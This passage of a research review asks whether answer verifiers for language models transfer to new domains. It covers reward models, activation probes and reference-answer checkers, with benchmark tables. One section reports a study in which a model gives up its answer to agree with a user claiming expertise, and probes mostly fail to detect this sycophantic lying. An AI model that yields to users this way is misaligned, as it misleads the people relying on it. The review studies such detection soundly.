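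It is also hard to predict whether a verifier will be too strict or too lenient in an unfamiliar subject. Pisano and Navigli tested mathematical scorers on planning puzzles, such as restacking blocks or delivering goods in the fewest moves. The PRM800K scorer accepted every sound solution but located the first error in fewer than 1% of the flawed ones. Skywork-PRM-7B, built on the same base model, accepted none of the sound solutions and located 13% of the errors.

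### Training on the new subjects

To build VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues took 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions from the same 14 categories and had Llama-3.1-8B write sixteen solutions to each. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, was given the correct answer and looked for the first bad step in each solution. Filtering left about 84,000 labelled solutions. The researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that 75% of the solutions had correct labels. They then used the data to further train a scorer already trained on PRM800K, which raised its gain in law from 0.97 points to 7.93.

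Some of this improvement might have come from training on more MMLU-Pro questions, whatever their subject. To test this, the researchers trained two more versions on equal amounts of data, one on only mathematics questions and the other on a random mix of subjects. The version trained on the mix did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so neither the question format nor the amount of data can explain the whole improvement.

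But the random mix included law, philosophy and history, so VersaPRM was tested on new questions from subjects it had trained on. Its results show that training on a subject improves verification in that subject, and they support a claim about 14 named domains. Testing for transfer to law would require leaving law out of the training data and then measuring the gain in law. History, which had only 81 training questions, gained least, and law, which had 500, gained most. Coverage could explain this, though health had 456 questions and gained only 2.14 points.

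The method also needs an answer key. When the researchers removed the correct answers and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labelling model's instructions, its agreement with their judgments fell from 83% to 7% on solutions it had originally labelled correct. The law firm has no answer key for its memos, so it could not use the method without paying lawyers to write one.

Even a scorer trained on a subject can be a poor judge of individual solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a process reward model on the VersaPRM data and tested it on held-out solutions from the same subjects. The model located the first error in 77% of flawed solutions but classified only 36% of sound ones as sound. The test labels were generated automatically, like the training labels, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Such a scorer can still be useful for ranking,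 because a sound solution may score higher than a flawed one even when both fall below the cut-off.

### Does the best type of verifier stay the best?

Even if a verifier trained on mathematics fails in another domain, the type of verifier that works best in mathematics might also work best there. Lee and colleagues tested this with four types, a discriminative and a generative version of both the outcome model and the process model. A discriminative verifier reads a solution and outputs a score directly, while a generative one first writes a critique and then a verdict. The generative verifiers write ten or more critiques of each solution, and the score is the average probability, across critiques, of the verdict "Yes, the solution is correct".

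In mathematics, the generative types beat the discriminative ones. Among the discriminative types, the process model beat the outcome model, as earlier research had found. Among the generative types, the outcome model was slightly ahead. The researchers then trained all four types on the VersaPRM data and tested them on the 14 categories, with solutions from five different models. This table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each verifier chose one of sixteen solutions:

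| Model writing the solutions | Majority voting | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative process | Generative outcome | Generative process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

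The generative outcome model, which won in mathematics, also came first in every row here, but the rest of the order changed. The discriminative process model lost its lead over the discriminative outcome model, and the generative process model fell to last place in three rows. Lee and colleagues call the generative process model uncompetitive, which seems too strong, since it beat both discriminative models in the other two rows and never trailed either by more than 1.5 points. A developer who relied on the mathematics results might have paid for step-by-step labels that worked no better than marking the final answers.

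The two experiments differed in more than subject. Humans labelled the mathematical steps, a language model labelled the others, and the second experiment used larger verifiers. The result shows that a ranking of methods can change in a new setting, but not that the subject alone caused the change.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, an outcome reward model and a process reward model did about equally well on familiar styles of logic. On unfamiliar styles, the outcome model did little better than guessing, while the process model kept an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on three of the six. So outcome scoring is not always the safer choice in a new domain. In both studies, though, the best verifier generated its verdict as text.

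### Why step-by-step scoring lost its lead

One of several explanations Lee and colleagues offer is that models sometimes make a mistake, correct it and still reach the right answer. Process models are trained on data that counts nothing after a mistake as correct, so they tend to reject these solutions. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15% of cases contain an error but end with the right answer. Process models did particularly badly on these cases, and larger process models did worse than smaller ones. Outcome models did better. They were using more than the final answer, because their performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

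Whether a verifier should reject a solution that contains an error but reaches the right answer depends on the standard of correctness. A multiple-choice test counts any solution with the right letter as correct, but a law firm might well want to reject a memo that misstates a statute, even if its conclusion is right. Part of the process models' disadvantage may therefore come from a test that scores only final answers.

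Length is another possible cause. Suppose a verifier misjudges 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejects a solution if any step looks wrong. It will reject about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 45% of correct thirty-step solutions. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version for scores formed by multiplying the step scores. If a solution has *T* steps, and the error in the logarithm of each step's score has an average variance of at least σ², then

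expected squared error in the log score ≥ (σ² − 2*k*ρ)*T*.

Here *k* is the number of steps over which errors can be correlated, and ρ limits how far nearby errors can cancel out. As long as σ² is greater than 2*k*ρ, the bound grows in proportion to solution length. The ceiling proved for outcome models does not depend on length, but only because the variance of their error is assumed to stay bounded however long the solution is. The theorems therefore cannot show that outcome models cope better with long solutions.

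The experiments provide more support. Both process models lost more accuracy than the outcome models as solutions grew longer. Across the 14 subjects, the generative process model's advantage over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with longer average solutions (a correlation of −0.61). For the discriminative process model, the correlation was only −0.06, so length explains little of the variation in its results across subjects.

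Noisy labels may explain more of the discriminative process model's poor performance. When the researchers flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative model's accuracy fell steeply, while the generative process model was more robust. Outside mathematics, the labels come from a language model and are often wrong. But when the researchers used a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to replace about 60% of the step labels, the discriminative model's accuracy with sixteen solutions rose only from 65.6% to 66.6%.

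The last explanation is that the generative process model trained mostly on short solutions but had to judge long ones. A language model wrote critiques of solutions as training data, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts agreed with the labels. An outcome critique needs one matching verdict, but a process critique needs a match at every step up to the first error, which is less likely for a long solution. About 51% of the outcome critiques were kept, compared with 28% of the process critiques overall and 14% of those in engineering. The generative process model's gains were smallest in the subjects with the greatest mismatch in length between the solutions it trained on and those it judged.

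The researchers tested this explanation by relaxing the filter. The share of process critiques that survived rose to 46%, and the length mismatch shrank by about a third. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, leaving the generative process model more than five points behind the generative outcome model. The filter may contribute to the problem, but these results do not suggest it is the main cause.

### One subject, or a new examination

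Lee and colleagues also trained each type of verifier on a single subject and tested it on that subject. The discriminative models did much worse than versions trained on all 14 subjects, while the generative models lost little and sometimes improved. A discriminative law verifier evidently benefits from examples in other subjects. However, the single-subject models also had far less training data. Unlike the comparison in *VersaPRM*, this one did not hold the amount of data constant, so it cannot separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more examples.

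They then tested the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro on two new sets of questions, MedQA from medicine and LEXam from law. Both generative types clearly beat both discriminative types. The generative outcome model did better than the generative process model on solutions by SmolLM3-3B and about as well on solutions by Gemma-2-9B. The ranking of the four types changed again and was now closer to the ranking in mathematics.

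This is good evidence that a generative verifier can work on a new exam in a subject it was trained on. It is weaker evidence of transfer between subjects, because the training data already included law and health. The test also covered only two solution-writing models. The researchers left out the other three because their answers were poor, in some cases worse than random guessing.

### Where transfer has worked

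Transfer within mathematics is easier to find. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a verifier with about two million parameters that reads the solution-writing model's activations at the end of each step. They trained it on either GSM8K, a set of school word problems, or MATH-500, then had it choose among eight solutions to each olympiad problem. Without any olympiad training, it beat a 55-million-parameter text-based verifier for all four sizes of solution-writing model and came close to a seven-billion-parameter mathematical process reward model.

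Those results show transfer, but the verifier had only a small advantage to lose. Even when Li and Zhu trained it on olympiad problems, it was only 0.6 to 1.6 points better than the best simple rule for each model, such as choosing the solution the model considered most probable. All the learned verifiers also missed many correct solutions that were among the eight. The source and target tasks also had a lot in common, since the same model wrote the solutions and every problem had a final answer to check. Li and Zhu leave subjects outside mathematics to future work.

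*ProofVerifier* (2026) reports similar success with written proofs. Its verifiers outperformed their base models on two proof benchmarks from other groups. A rival model trained on about 3,000 human labels from one of those benchmarks did better on that benchmark but worse on average across the two. Fitting a verifier closely to one set of labels can evidently reduce its accuracy elsewhere, even within proof checking.

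Transfer from symbolic logic to mathematics is weaker. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, generated chains of deductions checked by a theorem prover. They introduced an error at one step, recalculated the later steps to follow from it, and translated the result into ordinary language. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on these examples, its average F1 at finding the first error in mathematics solutions rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000.

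The steady rise suggests that practice at spotting invalid deductions carries over, although some of the gain may come from learning what the task requires. The final score is still low compared with the 73.5 that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reaches on the same benchmark, and Chi and Wang describe the transferred signal as weak. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) also found that training on formal logic and theorem proving made models better at checking reasoning in ordinary language.

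Pisano and Navigli provide the clearest evidence of transfer to medicine. They generated about a million reasoning steps from planning puzzles, and a planning program scored each step from 0 (an impossible move) to 1 (part of a best solution). Adding these steps to PRM800K raised a Llama-based scorer's F1 from 24.0 to 35.5 in medicine and from 25.0 to 36.6 in biology, with no training data from either subject. They suggest that planning puzzles teach a scorer to check whether the conditions for a step hold. In a sample of 100 cases, scorers with this training were better at catching unjustified assumptions.

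The planning steps also increased the amount of training data, so some of the improvement could be due to quantity. The scorer's F1 of 35.5 is also too low for clinical use. Still, the experiment suggests that adding planning steps is more promising than adding mathematics problems, at least for mistakes that a reader can spot without medical knowledge.

### Stronger models

These researchers' verifiers have at most 14 billion parameters and are much weaker than today's leading models. Some evidence suggests that small verifiers become less useful as the models they check improve. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote the solutions, Lee and colleagues' two discriminative verifiers beat majority voting by less than a point, although the generative outcome model still beat it by four. Zeng and colleagues found that VersaPRM did slightly better than majority voting, and better than the mathematical scorer,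 on law solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model than Llama-3.1-8B.

Newer general-purpose models are far better at finding errors, even without training as verifiers. Chi and Wang asked several of them to find the first invalid step in each of 100 synthetic logic problems. GPT-4o found it in 16% of the problems, GPT-5 in 58% and Gemini 3.1 in 83%. These figures come from a single domain, so they do not show how much of the improvement extends to law or medicine.

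Zeng and colleagues trained a second version of VersaPRM on the same 14 subjects, starting from a Qwen model that specialises in mathematics instead of a general-purpose Llama model. This version did worse, which they attribute to the Qwen model's limited knowledge of other subjects. If they are right, there is some reason to expect a verifier built on a current general-purpose model to do better in law than VersaPRM did, even with the same training data.

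## Do correctness signals inside a model carry over between kinds of question?

Probes use a model's internal activations, which reward models do not. Some researchers hope to find a pattern in these activations that marks correctness in every subject. Probes trained on one set of short factual questions often work on other such sets. They do much worse on questions that take several steps, and on some datasets they rank wrong answers above right ones. Training on several datasets helps, but it is unclear whether this finds a general signal or combines several signals that each work only on some kinds of question.

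### A probe made from two averages

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave language models thousands of questions and recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. At any one layer, these activations are a list of several thousand numbers. After grading the answers, the researchers averaged the activations for questions the model got right (μ_true) and for those it got wrong (μ_false). The correctness direction is the difference between the two averages:

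*w* = μ_true − μ_false.

For a new question with activations *h*, the score is the distance along this direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(*h*) = (*h* − μ) · *w* / ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Suppose the activations were only two numbers long, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with activations (3, 2) scores (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.1. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a correct answer.

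This probe runs before the model has written anything, so every answer to a question gets the same score. The law firm could use it to decide which questions to send to a lawyer, but not to choose among sixteen drafts. A probe that runs after the answer can give each draft its own score.

### From trivia to word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on five other sets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the question text alone. The table gives the range of AUROC across six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

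| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Text classifier trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, but the probe did better on most of the other sets. A developer who compared the two only on trivia would have chosen the one that transfers less well.

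The probe scored near chance on GSM8K however many trivia questions it was trained on. On trivia, about 160 training questions were enough for reasonable performance, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so the activations contained a signal that the trivia probe did not detect. These models got only 11% to 44% of the word problems right, far below current models, and the probe ran before they had done any working. A probe that ran partway through a solution might do better.

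The number of steps may explain the failure. The presence of numbers alone cannot, because the same probes did well on simple sums. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of increasing complexity. Probes trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about which country a city is in, but probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

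A probe also transferred poorly between two counting tasks. It was trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, and it scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Both tasks used the same kind of facts, so a change of subject cannot explain the gap, but superficial differences such as statement length might.

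Factual and mathematical probes may also rely on different information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, either from its own activations or from another model's on the same question. Overall, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could do well just by detecting which questions are hard for models in general.

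The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, across all three models and all three datasets, but no advantage in mathematics. A plausible explanation is that a factual probe partly detects whether this particular model has stored the fact, while a mathematical probe mostly detects how hard the problem is. If so, there is little reason to expect a probe trained on factual questions to work on mathematics.

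### When a probe ranks answers backwards

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with a right or wrong answer and trained probes on the activations at the end. The training questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. On new TruthfulQA questions, the probes had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. On HaluEval, where each question also comes with a passage, the same probes scored 0.18 to 0.47. Probes refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99.

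Someone who used a probe with an AUROC of 0.18 to choose between one right and one wrong answer would choose correctly only 18% of the time. Tossing a coin, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.5, would be right half the time, so using this probe would be worse than guessing.

Reversing the probe's ranking would turn its AUROC of 0.18 into 0.82, but the user can't know to reverse it without labels from the new domain. A few labels would usually reveal the problem, since the probe would rank only about two in ten pairs correctly. With slightly more, the user could refit the probe. Cho and colleagues found that 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the full-data AUROC on GPT-2, a small older model, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes its direction from 50.

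Comparisons between numbers show how a correctness signal can reverse. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number is smaller than another. The classifier got every one wrong, presumably because the order of numbers that makes a "larger" statement true makes a "smaller" statement false. On the same test, probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 were right 7% of the time for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 55% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison did much better. They were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, where the wording classifier was right only 49% of the time.

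Negation can cause the same reversal, depending on which layer the activations come from. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC was close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

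In the early layers, the direction that separates true from false depends on whether the sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, a direction that works for both kinds of sentence accounts for more of the difference between true and false statements. Someone who validated only on affirmative statements would have no reason to prefer the middle layers. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement also made the best direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question, and probes trained without the question often did worse when it was added.

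### Five kinds of truth, and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They used true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, events in fiction and ethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds did well on the other four.

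The same probes performed close to chance at detecting sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect examples, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. If the model switched from its first answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. This label concerns honesty rather than correctness, because switching from a wrong answer to a right one also counts as a lie. The probes may therefore have failed partly because the label's meaning changed.

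Another test changed the meaning of the label even more. The prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, as one might expect if the labels were reversed but the model's activations were not.

Training on conversations also seems to affect transfer. In Llama versions without this training, probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A probe validated on one version of a model may therefore need retesting after an update.

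Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well in each as the best individual probe. This shows that a single direction can work in all of these domains, even though training on one of them usually does not find it. The result does not show transfer, because the training data included sycophantic lying.

### Predicting transfer from geometry

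If two probes have similar directions, each should work in the other's domain. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the cosine accounted for only 56% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.56).

The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight. The activations in these experiments had 8,192 dimensions but varied substantially along fewer than 100. Two probes can point in different directions along the rest without disagreeing about any answer. The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to directions along which the target data vary more:

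cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) × √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)).

Here *w*_A is the source probe's direction, *w*_B is the direction of a probe fitted in the target domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target examples.

Suppose *w*_A is (1, 3) and *w*_B is (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they point in roughly opposite directions. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 100 in the target data, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The two probes would then rank most answers in a similar order.

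This measure predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, which is less surprising than it sounds because a probe fitted in the target domain was nearly always right there, so a source probe that agreed with it was too. The measure may also explain the HaluEval reversal. Cho and colleagues found an ordinary cosine of only 0.08 in magnitude between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions, which would suggest scores near 0.5, not 0.18, but the Mahalanobis cosine may have been strongly negative.

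The law firm could not use this measure to predict whether a probe will work on its memos. It could estimate Σ from unlabelled memos, but to fit *w*_B it would need memos that lawyers have already judged. With those labels, it could test the source probe directly.

### Transfer in one direction only

Probes can transfer well from one task to another but poorly in the other direction. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 27B just after an answer. The tasks were trivia questions and MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The MNLI probe had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, close to the trivia probe's 0.986. The trivia probe had an AUROC of only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for the MNLI probe.

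These probes predicted whether the model would call its own answer correct, not whether the answer was correct. Gemma called 68% of its wrong trivia answers correct, so even a perfect predictor of its verdicts would be a poor verifier. Still, the asymmetry shows that a successful test in one direction does not establish success in the other. An ordinary cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the asymmetry, but the Mahalanobis cosine could because it depends on which dataset is the target.

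Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved probes between three question sets and measured how much more accurate they were than always guessing the more common label. Probes on a Llama model kept 81% of this margin on average. On Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse on average than always guessing the more common label.

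Probes may not transfer even between question sets on the same subject. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and changed one factor at a time. The probes' average AUROC on new MedQA questions was 0.775.

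| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style, such as clinical shorthand | 0.10 |
| Exam set, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam set, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, has the same subject and four-option format as MedQA, yet moving to it did far more damage than moving to unfamiliar specialties. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's style made no difference. By elimination, the researchers suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong options were written, though they did not test this directly.

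The medical probes also tended to reject correct sentences containing a negation. Their cut-offs were unreliable, and for one model the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. For the two larger models, asking the model whether the answer was correct and using the probability of "yes" worked about as well as the probe.

Some probes do transfer to a new dataset. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports scores of 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval questions, the dataset on which the TruthfulQA probes failed. Its probes look for claims that a source text does not support, which is probably closer to what HaluEval requires than spotting misconceptions. Even so, the default cut-off was wrong after transfer. Other high scores call for more caution. For example, *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between geography, science and history, but all its examples shared a template.

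### Is CLUE a general-purpose verifier?

The verifier in *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the activations at the start of a model's reasoning from those at the end, at every layer. It averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect mathematics solutions, then accepts a new solution if its difference is closer to the correct average. On competition problems, it classified 78% to 85% of solutions correctly.

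Liang and colleagues describe CLUE as a general-purpose verifier and support this with a test on WebInstruct-verified, a dataset that includes physics, law, finance and the humanities. But they first recomputed both averages using 5,000 training questions from WebInstruct, so the test does not measure transfer from mathematics. CLUE was right on 60.4% of one model's solutions and 59.2% of another's, beating GPT-4o, which scored 54.0% and 48.1% as a judge without reference answers. Always giving the more common verdict would have scored 68.4% and 56.1%, so CLUE did worse than a constant guess for the first model and about three points better for the second. These accuracy figures are weak support for calling CLUE general-purpose, though its scores might still rank solutions usefully.

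A better test of transfer applied the mathematics averages, unchanged, to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model wrote 64 solutions per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Nemotron-1.5B | Polaris-4B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution at random | 41.9 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| CLUE's top choice | 46.5 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| Majority vote of all 64 | 44.4 | 56.6 | 61.1 |
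| Majority vote of CLUE's top 16 | 44.4 | 59.6 | 62.6 |

Outside mathematics, CLUE's top choice beat a random pick for two models and lost to it for the third. Using CLUE to narrow the vote helped by at most three points. In mathematics, its top choice raised Nemotron's accuracy on one competition from 45.0% to 66.7%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the separation between right and wrong solutions is "a fundamental property of reasoning", but one would also expect gains this small and mixed if most of the signal were specific to mathematics.

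### One general signal, or many local ones?

These failures could mean that models have no general correctness signal, only separate ones for separate tasks, in which case each new domain needs its own probe. Alternatively, a general signal could exist, but a probe trained on one domain also picks up patterns specific to that domain, which obscure the signal. In that case, training on more domains should eventually produce a probe that works in new ones.

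A probe can work in every domain it was trained on without finding a correctness signal that those domains share. Suppose correctness affects only the first number in the activations for trivia, only the second for medicine and only the third for law. A probe that adds the first two numbers would work for both trivia and medicine, even though their signals are separate, and it would be useless for law. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their joint probe could be a combination of this kind.

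Testing on a dataset left out of the training is more informative. Cho and colleagues trained probes on three of four datasets at a time, tested them on the fourth, and compared them with probes trained only on TruthfulQA. Average AUROC on the other datasets rose from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B. This is the best evidence for a shared signal, because the test dataset supplied no training labels.

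However, the average leaves out HaluEval, the dataset where single-dataset probes had done worst. The smallest GPT-2 model did not improve, and two larger ones gained only four to five points. The models that improved more were larger and also trained to follow instructions, so either difference could explain their gains.

Ying and colleagues argue that both readings are partly right. They trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. The first few directions worked across all the domains. After removing the shared directions, they could still find directions that worked in a single domain and were near chance elsewhere.

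They then shifted a model's activations along each kind of direction while it answered factual questions. The domain-specific directions mostly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one reduced it slightly. The general direction may play little part in how the model produces answers, but the test used only factual questions, which favoured the directions taken from factual data.

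For short factual statements, the evidence favours a shared correctness signal, at least in the larger models, though a probe trained on one dataset often misses it. There is no comparable evidence for multi-step reasoning, and in some cases there may be little signal to find. When Poulis and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether three-step sums were correct, even a probe trained on such sums had an AUROC of only 0.59. If a model has not computed the answer, a probe cannot recover it from the activations, however many domains the probe is trained on.

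Fifty labelled memos might be enough for the law firm to fit a probe, but it would need other labelled memos to test the probe. Memos are also much longer than the statements in most of these experiments. The firm would also need access to a model's activations, which companies selling the leading models generally do not provide. *Grounding Probes* avoids this problem by running a separate open model over the finished text and using that model's activations.

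## Does checking against a reference answer, a test or a proof make a verifier general?

Reward models and probes judge an answer without access to the correct one. A verifier with a reference answer only has to check whether two answers are equivalent, and a proof checker only has to apply fixed rules of logic. Neither task depends much on the subject, and the best of these verifiers stay accurate on new sets of questions, though their mistakes vary considerably from subject to subject. Someone also has to supply the reference answers, tests or formal statements in each new domain, and the verifier cannot correct mistakes in them.

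### Comparing instead of judging

Suppose the reference answer is 3/4 and a model answers 6/8. Since 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 are both 24, the fractions are equal. The check is the same whether the fraction is a probability or a share of an estate, and the verifier needs no idea how to solve the problem. (It does need to read the question, which may have asked for lowest terms.)

A legal holding, the rule on which a court decides a case, is harder to compare with a reference. The reference might be "A non-compete clause signed after employment begins is unenforceable without new consideration." One draft memo states that an employer must give an existing employee something of value in return for signing, or the clause has no effect. This is the same rule, but only a reader who knows what "consideration" means in contract law can tell. Another draft states that the employer must pay the employee for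 signing. This rule is narrower, because a promotion could also count as consideration. Comparing a draft with the reference therefore requires some legal knowledge, though less than writing the draft does.

The sciences fall in between. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about the work done in pushing a box, with the reference answer 4.9 J. A rule-based program rejected "4.9 N·m", although a joule is a newton-metre. In a question about torque, the two answers would not be interchangeable, because physicists do not measure torque in joules.

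Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, divide the task into two steps:

verdict = ψ(ε(*q*, *r*), *a*).

Here *q* is the question, *r* the model's response and *a* the reference answer. The function ε finds the final answer in the response, and ψ gives 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it is not. Finding the final answer can also fail, since a long response may contain several provisional answers. Fixed rules work poorly on unfamiliar formats at either step. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Math-Verify, a rule-based mathematics program, judged 87% of mathematics answers correctly but accepted almost none of the correct multiple-choice answers.

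### New exams, familiar kinds of answer

Chen and colleagues' verifier, xVerify, is a language model fine-tuned to make these comparisons. They trained versions with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 43,000 examples, drawn from 15 models' responses to 17 question sets. They tested xVerify on seven new question sets, with responses from 19 models, four of them new. People checked every label in both test sets.

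| Verifier | Accuracy, familiar sets (%) | Accuracy, new sets (%) | F1 in mathematics, familiar sets | F1 in mathematics, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion | 96.9 | 95.5 | 93.7 | 80.0 |
| xVerify, 32 billion | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 96.4 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| Math-Verify | 65.9 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 64.2 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-accept rate, not the F1 used earlier for locating errors. In mathematics, it fell much further than accuracy did. The largest xVerify lost almost six points of F1 but less than one point of accuracy. Most of that fall comes from a drop in the share of correct answers, which the reported scores imply was about 45% for the familiar mathematics answers and a little over 20% for the new ones. When fewer answers are correct, the same number of mistakes lowers F1 more. At the error rate it had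 on the familiar answers, the largest version would have had an F1 of about 92 on the new ones.

The smallest version did get worse on the new mathematics sets, where its scores imply that it missed at least 19% of the correct answers, compared with at most 12% in the familiar sets.

These are good results for a verifier that needs little compute, on questions it had never seen. But the new sets used the same four question types as the training data: multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification. The results show that xVerify works on new questions of these types, but they don't show that it could compare two paragraphs of legal reasoning.

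### Four sciences

Ma and colleagues built a similar verifier, General-Verifier, to reward models during training in many subjects. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 answer questions collected from the web and compare each answer with the reference. They then trained General-Verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to reproduce Gemini's comparisons and verdicts. On 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, General-Verifier accepted 78.7% and a rule-based program accepted 22.2%. The difference was especially large in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms. However, the test contained no answers that Gemini had rejected, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

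*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from another group, tested both verifiers on wrong answers as well. It has about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with reference answers. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the responses, which averaged more than 4,500 tokens, and human annotators trained in these subjects labelled them. Each verifier saw either the whole response or only the final answer, and with each input it could write at most 8 tokens or at most about 4,000. Models that reason before giving a verdict, including General-Verifier, produced no usable verdict on whole responses within 8 tokens.

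The next table covers the condition with whole responses and long outputs. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model with no special training as a verifier. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers accepted, then the percentage of wrong answers accepted.

| Subject | Base rate (%) | xVerify, 8 billion | Qwen3-14B | General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36 | 56 / 4 | 80 / 12 | 88 / 42 |
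| Chemistry | 34 | 97 / 4 | 96 / 9 | 89 / 32 |
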